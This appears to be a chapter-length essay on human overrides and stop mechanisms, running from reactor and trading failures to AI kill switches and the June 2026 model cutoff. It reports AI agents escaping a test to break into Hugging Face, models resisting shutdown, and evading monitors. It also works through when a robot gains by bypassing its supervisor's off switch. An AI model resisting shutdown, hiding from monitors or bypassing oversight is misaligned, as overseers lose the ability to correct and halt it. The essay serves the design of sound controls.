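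The operators had a light that appeared to show the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They could see the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, but had no gauge for the level in the reactor itself. Their training had taught them to fear overfilling the system, because a system full of water is hard to keep at a safe pressure. So within minutes they shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle.

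The water level in the pressuriser was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system, even though the reactor was losing water. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the presidential commission on the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

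The operators were following their training and their instruments, so more determination or vigilance would not have helped them. The regulator responded by setting conditions on the override. Operators of similar reactors could still stop the emergency pumps, but they had to keep them running until specified readings showed that it was safe to stop. Most importantly, the water had to be at least 50°F below its boiling point.

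### Judges who overrule a risk score

Accidents are a biased sample of overrides, because an override that goes well rarely makes the news. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well people override an algorithm in ordinary decisions. In a large American city, an algorithm scores arrested people on how likely they are to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, then recommends releasing or detaining them. A judge makes the decision. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided the 37,855 cases in the study. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained, overriding it in 18% of cases overall.

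A simple comparison of outcomes would be unfair, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them get into trouble, however good her judgment. The study therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 people out of 100, the comparison is with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is

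judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

where misconduct means missing court or being arrested again. A positive number means that the judge's overrides made things worse.

Nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released, so the researchers relied on how the court assigns cases. Within a given shift, it assigns defendants to judges almost at random, so the judges see similar people. Among defendants below a given risk score, the researchers compared the share each judge released with the misconduct that followed. They then extended the trend to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released them all.

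On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance at choosing which cases to override.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the worse ones, and for people who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another person on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

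The study tests a cursory kind of human review, because the judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes. An arrest is also not proof of a crime, and it depends partly on where the police look. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the good 10%, so the city could not let only those judges override the machine. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that an experienced professional with the final say will improve on a machine's decisions.

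### When overriding pays

A person who sincerely believes the machine is wrong can save an aircraft by overriding it, or melt a reactor. The important questions are how often such beliefs are right, and how much harm comes from overriding wrongly or from failing to override when needed.

Suppose that a person who disagrees with the machine is right with probability q. A correct override saves B, and a wrong one costs C. The average gain from overriding is

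qB − (1 − q)C

which is positive when

q > C / (B + C)

If B is 10 and C is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who is right only one time in ten should override, because the one success saves 10 and the nine mistakes lose 9. If B is 1 and C is 10, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who is right nine times in ten should then leave the machine alone, because the nine successes save 9 and the one mistake loses 10.

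MCAS resembles the first case. It was meant to improve handling in unusual conditions, so switching it off needlessly on a normal flight would have done little harm, while switching it off when it was wrong could save everyone on board. Pilots should have been able to stop it with one movement, on suspicion alone. Emergency cooling resembles the reversed case. Leaving the pumps on too long might damage some equipment, but stopping them too early can destroy the core, so an operator should need strong evidence first. The same reasoning supports Airbus's limits, since a pilot rarely has a good reason to stall an airliner. It no longer supports them when a sensor fails, because q then rises sharply.

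It is important that q is the chance of being right *when the person disagrees*, which can be far lower than the person's general accuracy. If the machine errs in a share p of cases, and the person objects to a share s of those errors and a share f of the machine's correct actions, then

q = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, as before, that the payment agent makes one serious error in 10,000 decisions. If a clerk catches every error but also wrongly queries 1% of the good payments, only about 1% of her objections are correct, so q is about 1%. Suppose also that a needless query costs £20 in staff time and delay, and stopping a fraud saves £20,000. Querying is then worthwhile whenever q exceeds 20/20,020, or about 0.1%, so she should keep querying payments even though about 99 in 100 of her objections are mistaken. Her manager should take this into account when judging her false alarms.

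The calculation reverses when the agent has blocked a payment as suspicious and the clerk wants to release it. Releasing it saves £20 if she is right and costs £20,000 if she is wrong, so she would need to be 99.9% sure. One click should therefore be enough to hold a payment, but releasing a blocked one should require a phone call to the supplier on a known number and a second person's agreement.

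### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up harms without accounting for who suffers them. A stranger may become the victim of a crime if a judge wrongly releases someone, and an innocent person may lose a job or a home if she wrongly detains them. Adding these harms together requires deciding how much each matters, and an engineer should not settle that by picking two numbers.

The rule also assumes that the person deciding cares about B and C, when they may care more about blame. Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that judges suffer less for a mistake when they can share responsibility for it with the recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When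 the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to normal, and misconduct changed little throughout. A supervisor may likewise leave a machine alone because nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with it, or override it because its mistakes make the news.

The rule also leaves out the right to a human decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR partly recognises. A defendant might reasonably want to put their case to someone who can change the outcome, even if that person is less accurate than the algorithm. If a city took the override away from its judges, it could no longer fairly hold them accountable for detaining the wrong people. Someone else would have to answer for those detentions, perhaps whoever chose the algorithm and its threshold.

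These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they do not justify unlimited discretion. A court could let judges override the algorithm only if they state a reason that was not factored into it, and could publish the outcomes of those overrides. Defendants would still get a hearing, and judges would have less room to react to recent news.

### An acceptance test

An override should pass a test before the wholesaler relies on it, and the wholesaler should set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. For the payment agent, the clerk might have to stop at least 95% of bad payments before the money leaves, and wrongly stop no more than 2% of good ones. The test also has to check the next morning that every cancelled payment is still cancelled.

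The drills should involve the people who will do the job, on an ordinary working day and without warning. Each simulated fault should come with everything a real one would set off, including misleading alerts and phone calls from impatient suppliers. Some drills should start late, when the agent has already sent three bad payments and a fourth is pending, because the Ethiopian crew's switches might have helped them more a minute earlier. Others should copy Three Mile Island and make the agent right but seemingly wrong, such as when it pays a genuine supplier that has changed banks.

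A few successful drills are weak evidence that an override is reliable. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n drills without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when r is roughly 3/n, so even after 30 perfect drills the true failure rate could be nearly 10%. To claim with 95% confidence that the override fails less than 5% of the time, the wholesaler needs 59 drills without a failure. At one planted invoice each working day, that takes about three months, during which someone should approve every payment by hand.

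The drills also supply s and f, the shares of bad and good payments that the clerk stops. The wholesaler can combine these with the agent's real error rate to calculate q and check whether it exceeds the threshold. The wholesaler should not take q directly from the drills, because they contain far more errors than ordinary work.

Once the agent is running, the log has to record every override: what the agent proposed, what the person did instead, how long it took and why. The Lion Air crew that landed safely on 28 October reported several faults but not that they had used the cutout switches, so the next morning's crew could not learn from the logbook what had saved the previous flight.

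Cases where the clerk does not override the agent matter as much, and they are harder to record. Each week somebody should thoroughly check a random sample of the payments she saw and let through. If some are fraudulent, the wholesaler should find out whether she missed the fraud or had doubts and did not act. A log with no overrides could mean that the agent is excellent or that staff are afraid to override it.

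Counting overrides does not show whether they were good, since the best and worst judges in the bail study had similar override rates. The wholesaler needs to know outcomes but, like the researchers, it cannot tell from a cancelled payment alone whether the payment was legitimate. It can solve most of this problem by calling the supplier after every cancellation. If it employs several clerks, it can also assign payments to them at random, so that differences in their results reflect their judgment rather than the invoices they received.

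The override should be tested again whenever the agent's powers change. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight. According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and left its classification unchanged, but nobody tested a failed sensor together with all the alarms it would set off. If the wholesaler raises its agent's limit from £50,000 to £200,000, the old drills don't show that the override works for the larger payments, and a person should approve those until the override has passed the test again.

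## Building a stop mechanism

A clerk who cancels one bad payment leaves the agent running. If the agent is sending a bad payment every few seconds, or nobody can tell which payments are bad, she needs to halt the agent itself. Machine builders have dealt with this problem for much longer than software firms, and they learned early that there is more than one way to stop a machine.

### Cutting the power or braking first

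The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains that category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, says the category should be based on a risk assessment of the particular machine.

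Cutting the power can be the slowest way to stop a machine, and it can be dangerous. A heavy saw blade may spin for a minute after its motor loses power, while a motor that brakes the blade can stop it in seconds. A lifting magnet that loses power drops its load. But a category 1 stop needs the machine's own drive to work for a few more seconds, and the drive may be what has failed. Engineers can get most of the benefits of both methods by ordering a controlled stop and cutting the power after a fixed time, whether or not the machine has stopped. The wholesaler can do the same with its payment agent, giving it ten seconds to finish recording the current payment before cutting off its access to the bank.

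The red emergency button is only a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* calls it a "complementary protective measure" because it does nothing until somebody presses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who died ten days after falling at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. The steps caught his shirt and tightened it around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, which anyone was free to use.

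Engineers therefore rely first on guards and automatic trips. A light beam in front of a metal press can stop the press when a hand breaks the beam, and a pressure sensor in a chemical plant can shut off the feed. A trip works even when an operator is distracted or reluctant to cause a fuss. But it can't detect anything its sensor doesn't measure, which is a reason to keep the button.

### When standing still is dangerous

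A press has an obvious safe state, which is to stop. The ram holds still and nobody gets hurt, though the factory loses some output. An aircraft at 35,000 feet has no safe state until it lands, so its designers have to let the crew switch off one component, such as the autopilot, while the pilots or another computer take over its work.

A safe stop mechanism is harder to build for a hospital than it looks, because much of the work that must continue happens outside the machine. Suppose software schedules drug doses and sends them to infusion pumps. If someone halts it at three in the morning, the pumps might continue at the last rate a nurse confirmed, but the nurses also need to know which patients are due which drugs at four. The safe state would include a recent printed or read-only copy of every patient's chart and enough staff to work from it. Without those, stopping the software could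 do more harm than the fault that prompted the stop.

In other systems, the order of the shutdown steps matters. The operators of a chemical reactor may need to shut off heat and raw materials first and keep the coolant flowing for hours. Stopping one train on a busy railway means warning the trains behind it. Perez treats the escalator, the process plant and the railway as increasingly difficult kinds of stop. He adds AI agents as a fourth kind, in which many parties share control and the system may get around an attempt to halt it.

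For any of these, the safe state should be written down before the system starts. The description should include what stops, what keeps running, who takes over, and how long they can manage, because an instruction to switch the system off covers only what stops.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it could not stop its own software. The details come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the SEC, the US markets regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

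The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

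In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting switched Power Peg on in the eighth server, which began sending small orders without counting them. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. It eventually lost more than $10 million for each minute of trading.

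Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". These were warnings, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit that nothing enforced. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

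The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and none to guide staff through a serious incident. The technology team instead tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight should have disconnected the router first and looked for the fault afterwards, and the rule for overrides supports this even without hindsight. Suppose ten minutes off the market would have cost $1 million in lost business and saved $100 million if the router was faulty. Disconnecting would have been worthwhile if the chance of a fault was above 1%. The staff could see billions of dollars of unexplained positions, so the chance was surely higher than that, but nobody had told them to decide by this threshold.

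Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically if their losses passed a limit, but the firm had not applied the idea to the router. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight in its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

A much shorter stop appears to have worked well two years earlier. On 6 May 2010, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account reproduced in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the program was designed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster when other traders pushed up the volume.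 The futures fell 5.1% in about thirteen minutes.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second and that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had grown from its usual one step to 26. Prices steadied after trading resumed, and the futures rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

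The exchange's software stopped trading when the market met a condition its designers had chosen in advance. It needed no information about the fund's program. The designers could let weak evidence trigger the stop because a needless five-second pause does very little harm.

It is impossible to know whether buyers would have returned without the pause. The pause also covered only that contract, and many individual shares kept falling after it ended. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. Kirilenko and colleagues still favour short pauses, provided the market reopens through a coordinated procedure. Otherwise, the fastest traders can go back to competing with everyone else on speed.

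### The kill functions that trading rules require

European law requires several separate stops for automated trading. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, calls one of them "kill functionality". A trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange where it trades. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Without that record, a firm with one faulty algorithm would have to cancel all its orders.

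The kill function alone would not have saved Knight, because it only cancels unexecuted orders. It would not have reversed completed trades or stopped Knight's router from sending new orders. A different article of the regulation fits Knight's case better. It requires the trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

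The same regulation deals with the harm that stopping can cause. Firms must be able to shut a system down without causing disorderly trading, have other arrangements for managing the orders and positions it leaves behind, and test these plans every year. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, clarifies in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may use a mix of switches and procedures rather than a single button, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any chosen part of them, at once. This standard is also useful outside finance. If a company has a dozen systems to switch off, its staff should be able to stop them all with one decision, so that damage doesn't continue while they decide on each system separately.

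Exchanges need their own stop mechanism so that someone outside a trading firm can act if the firm's controls fail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member cannot do so for technical reasons, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

These rules may be less strict in practice than on paper. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published guidance for national supervisors because they had been applying the requirements differently, including those on automatic limits and testing.

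### Who can stop an AI system, and where

AI systems have more places to put a stop than a trading firm does, and those places have more owners. In *AI Kill Switches* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, November 2026), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out that the owner with technical control over each place may not be the developer. A stop at each place can also be narrow or broad. Someone can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and block one network address or many.

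Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, list who operates most of these controls and why each may fail. Putting the two together gives something like this:

| Where | Who operates the control | Narrow action | Broad action | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Developer or deployer | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everyone | The user opens another account |
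| Logins and permissions | Deployer, developer or cloud provider | Revoke one login | Revoke every known login | The agent holds logins nobody knows about |
| The model | Developer | Stop one running copy | Stop serving the model | Copies run on other people's machines |
| Chips and data centres | Data centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Shut the building down | The operator is unwilling or unreachable |
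| Networks | Internet carriers and exchanges | Block one address | Cut off a whole facility | One missed route is enough |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator | Cut off one site | Cut off a district | Backup power takes over |

Feldgoise and colleagues recommend finding the source of an incident, then choosing the least disruptive action that will halt it. That works only if a narrow enough control already exists. Perez describes a June 2026 US government order that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July.

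A narrow stop can also leave a system free to do harm elsewhere. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down, but could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI did not work out that the agents were its own until four days later. Hugging Face had protected itself, but it could not halt the agents, which could have attacked somebody else.

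Perez also looked for stops in 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found none in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, physical harms and incidents with AI agents mostly involved a lack of technical means to halt the system, while informational and economic harms mostly involved a lack of legal authority. The percentage is rough because two language models classified the incidents, and a report may not mention that someone eventually switched the system off. The difference between the two groups is more useful, because a law such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, or the kill switch that California is planning, can supply authority, but an agent's deployer still has to build the technical means to stop it.

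### Copies, open weights and dependence

A developer can stop a model that runs only on its own servers. But a model consists largely of a file of numbers called weights, which can be copied. When a developer releases the weights openly, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own hardware. The developer can take down the original file and ask people to stop using the model, but it cannot shut down their copies.

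Developers can lose control of closed models too. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The developer can use the licence to restrict what the firm may sell, but has no operational control over the adapted agent. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so the places that could run it are more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than those that could have trained it.

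*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) states that shutting a system down is relatively straightforward if it is confined to known data centres. Otherwise, someone has to find the hardware first. Even at a known site, cutting off the electricity may not be enough, since Colgan and colleagues report two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

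Most organisations have a more ordinary version of the copying problem. The wholesaler's developer may have left a test copy of the payment agent on a laptop with a working bank login, or the agent may have started a second process to clear a backlog. The simplest remedy is to put the stop at a point that every copy has to pass through. If only one program can instruct the bank, closing it stops payments from every copy, including the ones nobody remembers. This doesn't work for an agent that needs only an internet connection to do harm.

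A system's effects can also outlast it, because other people and machines may already have acted on its output by the time someone switches it off (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026). Suppose an agent has wrongly marked forty suppliers as fraudulent and the purchasing software has cancelled their orders. Halting the agent won't restore those orders, so the stop plan has to list the systems that use the agent's results.

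*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) warns organisations to plan for a shutdown that disrupts their daily work. Someone else may order the shutdown, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Dependence on the service also weakens a stop that an organisation does control, because a manager who knows that nobody can pay the wages without the agent will put off halting it. In that sense, a fallback for doing the work without the agent is part of the stop mechanism.

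### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the system leaves its stop mechanism alone. Even a machine without a survival instinct might interfere with it if being switched off would prevent the machine from reaching its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot wants whatever is best for a particular person but is not sure whether an action it is considering is good for her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

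Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If it waits, and she never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

So the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. The extra 2 is the value of her knowing something the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, a robot always gains by waiting when it is unsure whether its action is good or bad, and gains nothing when it is certain.

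People do make mistakes. Let e be the chance that she gets it wrong, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This beats 7 only when e is below 2/11, or about 18%. Above that, a robot designed only to serve her interests would do better to bypass her. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone, where nobody would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

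The supervisor's room for error shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident that its action is safe. If the robot puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting for her decision is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is her error rate. Waiting is then better only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. An overconfident robot would therefore bypass even a careful supervisor.

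In practice the two kinds of mistake have different rates. Developers refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 86% of the dangerous commands. If those are the rates for wrongly stopping good actions and wrongly allowing bad ones, waiting is worth 9 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.86, or almost exactly 7. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different groups of people and some of the developers' refusals were surely right. But it suggests that careless approval could do more harm than letting a few errors through, since in the model it removes the robot's reason to ask.

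(The paper itself uses a subtler kind of error, in which people are less likely to be wrong when more is at stake. That makes waiting more attractive than a fixed error rate does for the actions that matter most.)

A designer might respond by making the robot very unsure of itself. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that understates what it knows becomes less useful, and more so when it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks the model so that the person sends the robot a message, and finds that she has no incentive to lie.

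The game's main weakness is that it assumes a robot that already aims at the person's good. An agent built to clear an invoice queue has no such aim, and nobody can directly set a language model's uncertainty about human interests to 10%. The original paper also states that it covers only a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

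### Learning from being stopped

Agents that learn by trial and error can learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for fetching a box from the yard and 6 for sorting one indoors. Because it often rains, a worker halts the robot on half of its trips outside, which lowers the average for those trips to 5 points. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes from the yard. It might also learn to go out when the worker is at lunch and can't halt it.

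In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong worked out how to prevent this and called the result safe interruptibility. They treat an interruption as temporarily forcing the agent to behave differently. Some learning methods, known as "off-policy", can estimate the value of the best course of action even while the agent is following another one. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary, an agent using such a method can learn the same behaviour as if nobody had interrupted it, as long as there are limits on how often interruptions occur.

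Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting what an agent learns about its task. It does not give the agent a reason to accept being switched off, which is the problem the off-switch game addresses. It also assumes that interruptions work, but an agent that can plan and reach the controls might prevent them.

In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Until there is a reliable way to train this behavior out of them, the stop mechanism should work without the agent's cooperation. The wholesaler's agent should have no permission to change the payment program, create new logins or edit its own activity log. Whoever stops the agent should use the bank's records, not the agent's own report, to confirm that it has stopped.

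### A drill with two clocks

A stop mechanism needs a drill for the same reason an override does, but the measurements differ. *Time to halt* runs from the first bad action to the last one that takes effect. *Time to recover* runs from then until the organisation is doing its essential work again. Measuring only how long it takes to press the button leaves out most of both.

Suppose the wholesaler runs its drill at two in the morning on the day wages are due. It uses a copy of the whole payment system, connected to test accounts, and makes the agent pay £900 to the same account every four seconds. Staff know a drill is coming that month but not when.

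| Event | First drill | Second drill |
|---|---|---|
| Bad payments begin | 02:00:00 | 02:00:00 |
| Agent loses access to the bank | 02:16:00 | 02:00:40 |
| Last bad payment leaves | 02:31:00 | 02:00:40 |
| Test wages go out | 09:50 | 03:10 |
| Agent resumes work | 13:00 | 16:30 |

In the first drill, the engineer on call shuts down the agent's program after nine minutes, but a second copy takes over its queue. Finding the login that both copies use takes another seven minutes. By then the agent has ordered 240 payments, worth £216,000. The bank keeps sending the payments it has already accepted for another 15 minutes. The wages, due at eight, go out almost two hours late because nobody can produce the list of employees' payments without the agent.

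The wholesaler makes three changes. The payment program closes the agent's access after ten payments to the same account in an hour, which limits the loss to £9,000. It counts payments to the same account, rather than payments of the same amount, because a hundred warehouse staff may correctly receive the same wage. Closing the access also withdraws any payments still waiting at the bank. Every month, on the day before payday, the payroll manager saves a checked wage file that two people can send from the bank's website.

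In the second drill the agent stays off for longer than in the first, which is fine and perhaps even a good sign. Because the wages have been paid, the engineers can look for the fault properly instead of guessing under pressure, as Knight's staff had to.

Later drills should include less convenient conditions, such as the engineer on call not answering or the page with the stop control being down along with everything else. European trading rules require firms to test whether the right people can reach each other outside trading hours, and a drill can reveal a wrong phone number before an emergency. Some drills should also involve a false alarm, so that the wholesaler learns how much a needless halt costs. The cost may well be lower than managers fear, which would justify stopping on weaker evidence.

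The drill needs to end safely. In October 2011, ten months before its major loss, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery using made-up data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Before the wholesaler reconnects anything, someone should check that the £900 payments, the test accounts and the practice wage file have all been removed.

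## Deciding who may order a shutdown

A stop control is of little use if the engineer on call at two in the morning believes that only the finance director may use it. The agent will keep making payments while she tries to wake him. The wholesaler should therefore decide in advance who may order a stop. Its rule has to answer six questions.

| Question | The wholesaler's answer |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | The engineer on call, alone, or any director |
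| On what evidence? | Three payments she cannot explain within five minutes |
| How much does the order switch off? | The agent's access to the bank and nothing else |
| Who gets a warning? | The payroll manager and the developer, by phone, within ten minutes |
| Who reviews the order? | The finance director, by nine the next morning |
| Who pays if it was a mistake? | The company, and the engineer suffers no penalty |

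A government needs to answer the same questions, but doing so is harder because a large AI model may serve thousands of companies, and the official who wants to stop it knows less about it than its developer does.

An official needs stronger evidence to order a longer shutdown, because the cost grows with every hour. Suppose that halting a widely used model costs its customers $5 million an hour, and that an attack by the model would do $1 billion of damage. A six-hour shutdown would cost $30 million, so a 3% chance of an attack is enough to justify it. A 19-day shutdown would cost almost $2.3 billion, more than the damage from the attack, so no evidence would justify it. A good rule lets an official order a short shutdown on weak evidence and requires stronger evidence for each extension.

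### The cutoff of June 2026

The costs in that example are invented, but customers did wait nineteen days for full access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had withdrawn both models from everyone because it could not block only foreign nationals. The US Commerce Department's order, which came in a letter late on Friday 12 June 2026, covered even the company's own foreign employees.

The department did not publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on export regulations. These treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Officials can impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation. They had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls to restrict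 access to an AI model.

The regulations fit this use badly. They apply most naturally to a model's weights, which ordinary users never receive because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

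The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow workaround that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein still considered the facts unclear.

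Whichever account is right, the order was poorly matched to the risk. If people can get around a model's safeguards, Americans can do so as easily as foreigners. Officials distinguished between the two because they were using a law that treats people differently by nationality.

The order also looked biased against Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test. Only days before the order, Anthropic's own chief executive had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

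### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would create a power specifically for ordering shutdowns. The bill came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The fifteen-page bill answers most of the six questions, some better than others.

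It applies to companies that run a covered model, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The wholesaler is far too small to meet this definition, but if its payment agent runs on a covered model, an order to the developer could stop the agent. A start-up with a dangerous model and no sales last year would fall outside the definition. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, and could close such gaps.

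Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of one. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
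- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights

Only the unintended conduct has to cause a minimum amount of harm. If an agent edited a single log to hide a failed task from its monitors, that could be a covered incident even if nobody lost any money. The definition is broad because a model that evades its monitors is a warning of more serious incidents to come, but this breadth leaves much to the Secretary's judgment.

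The Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of a covered incident after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that the incident has occurred. The bill sets no standard of proof and does not require the action to be proportionate to the harm a shutdown would cause.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' summary from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, promises a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. But under the bill's text, the Secretary need only consider requiring graduated measures when writing the rules for companies. These measures include slowing the model down, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical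 infrastructure when writing these rules, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat this duty.

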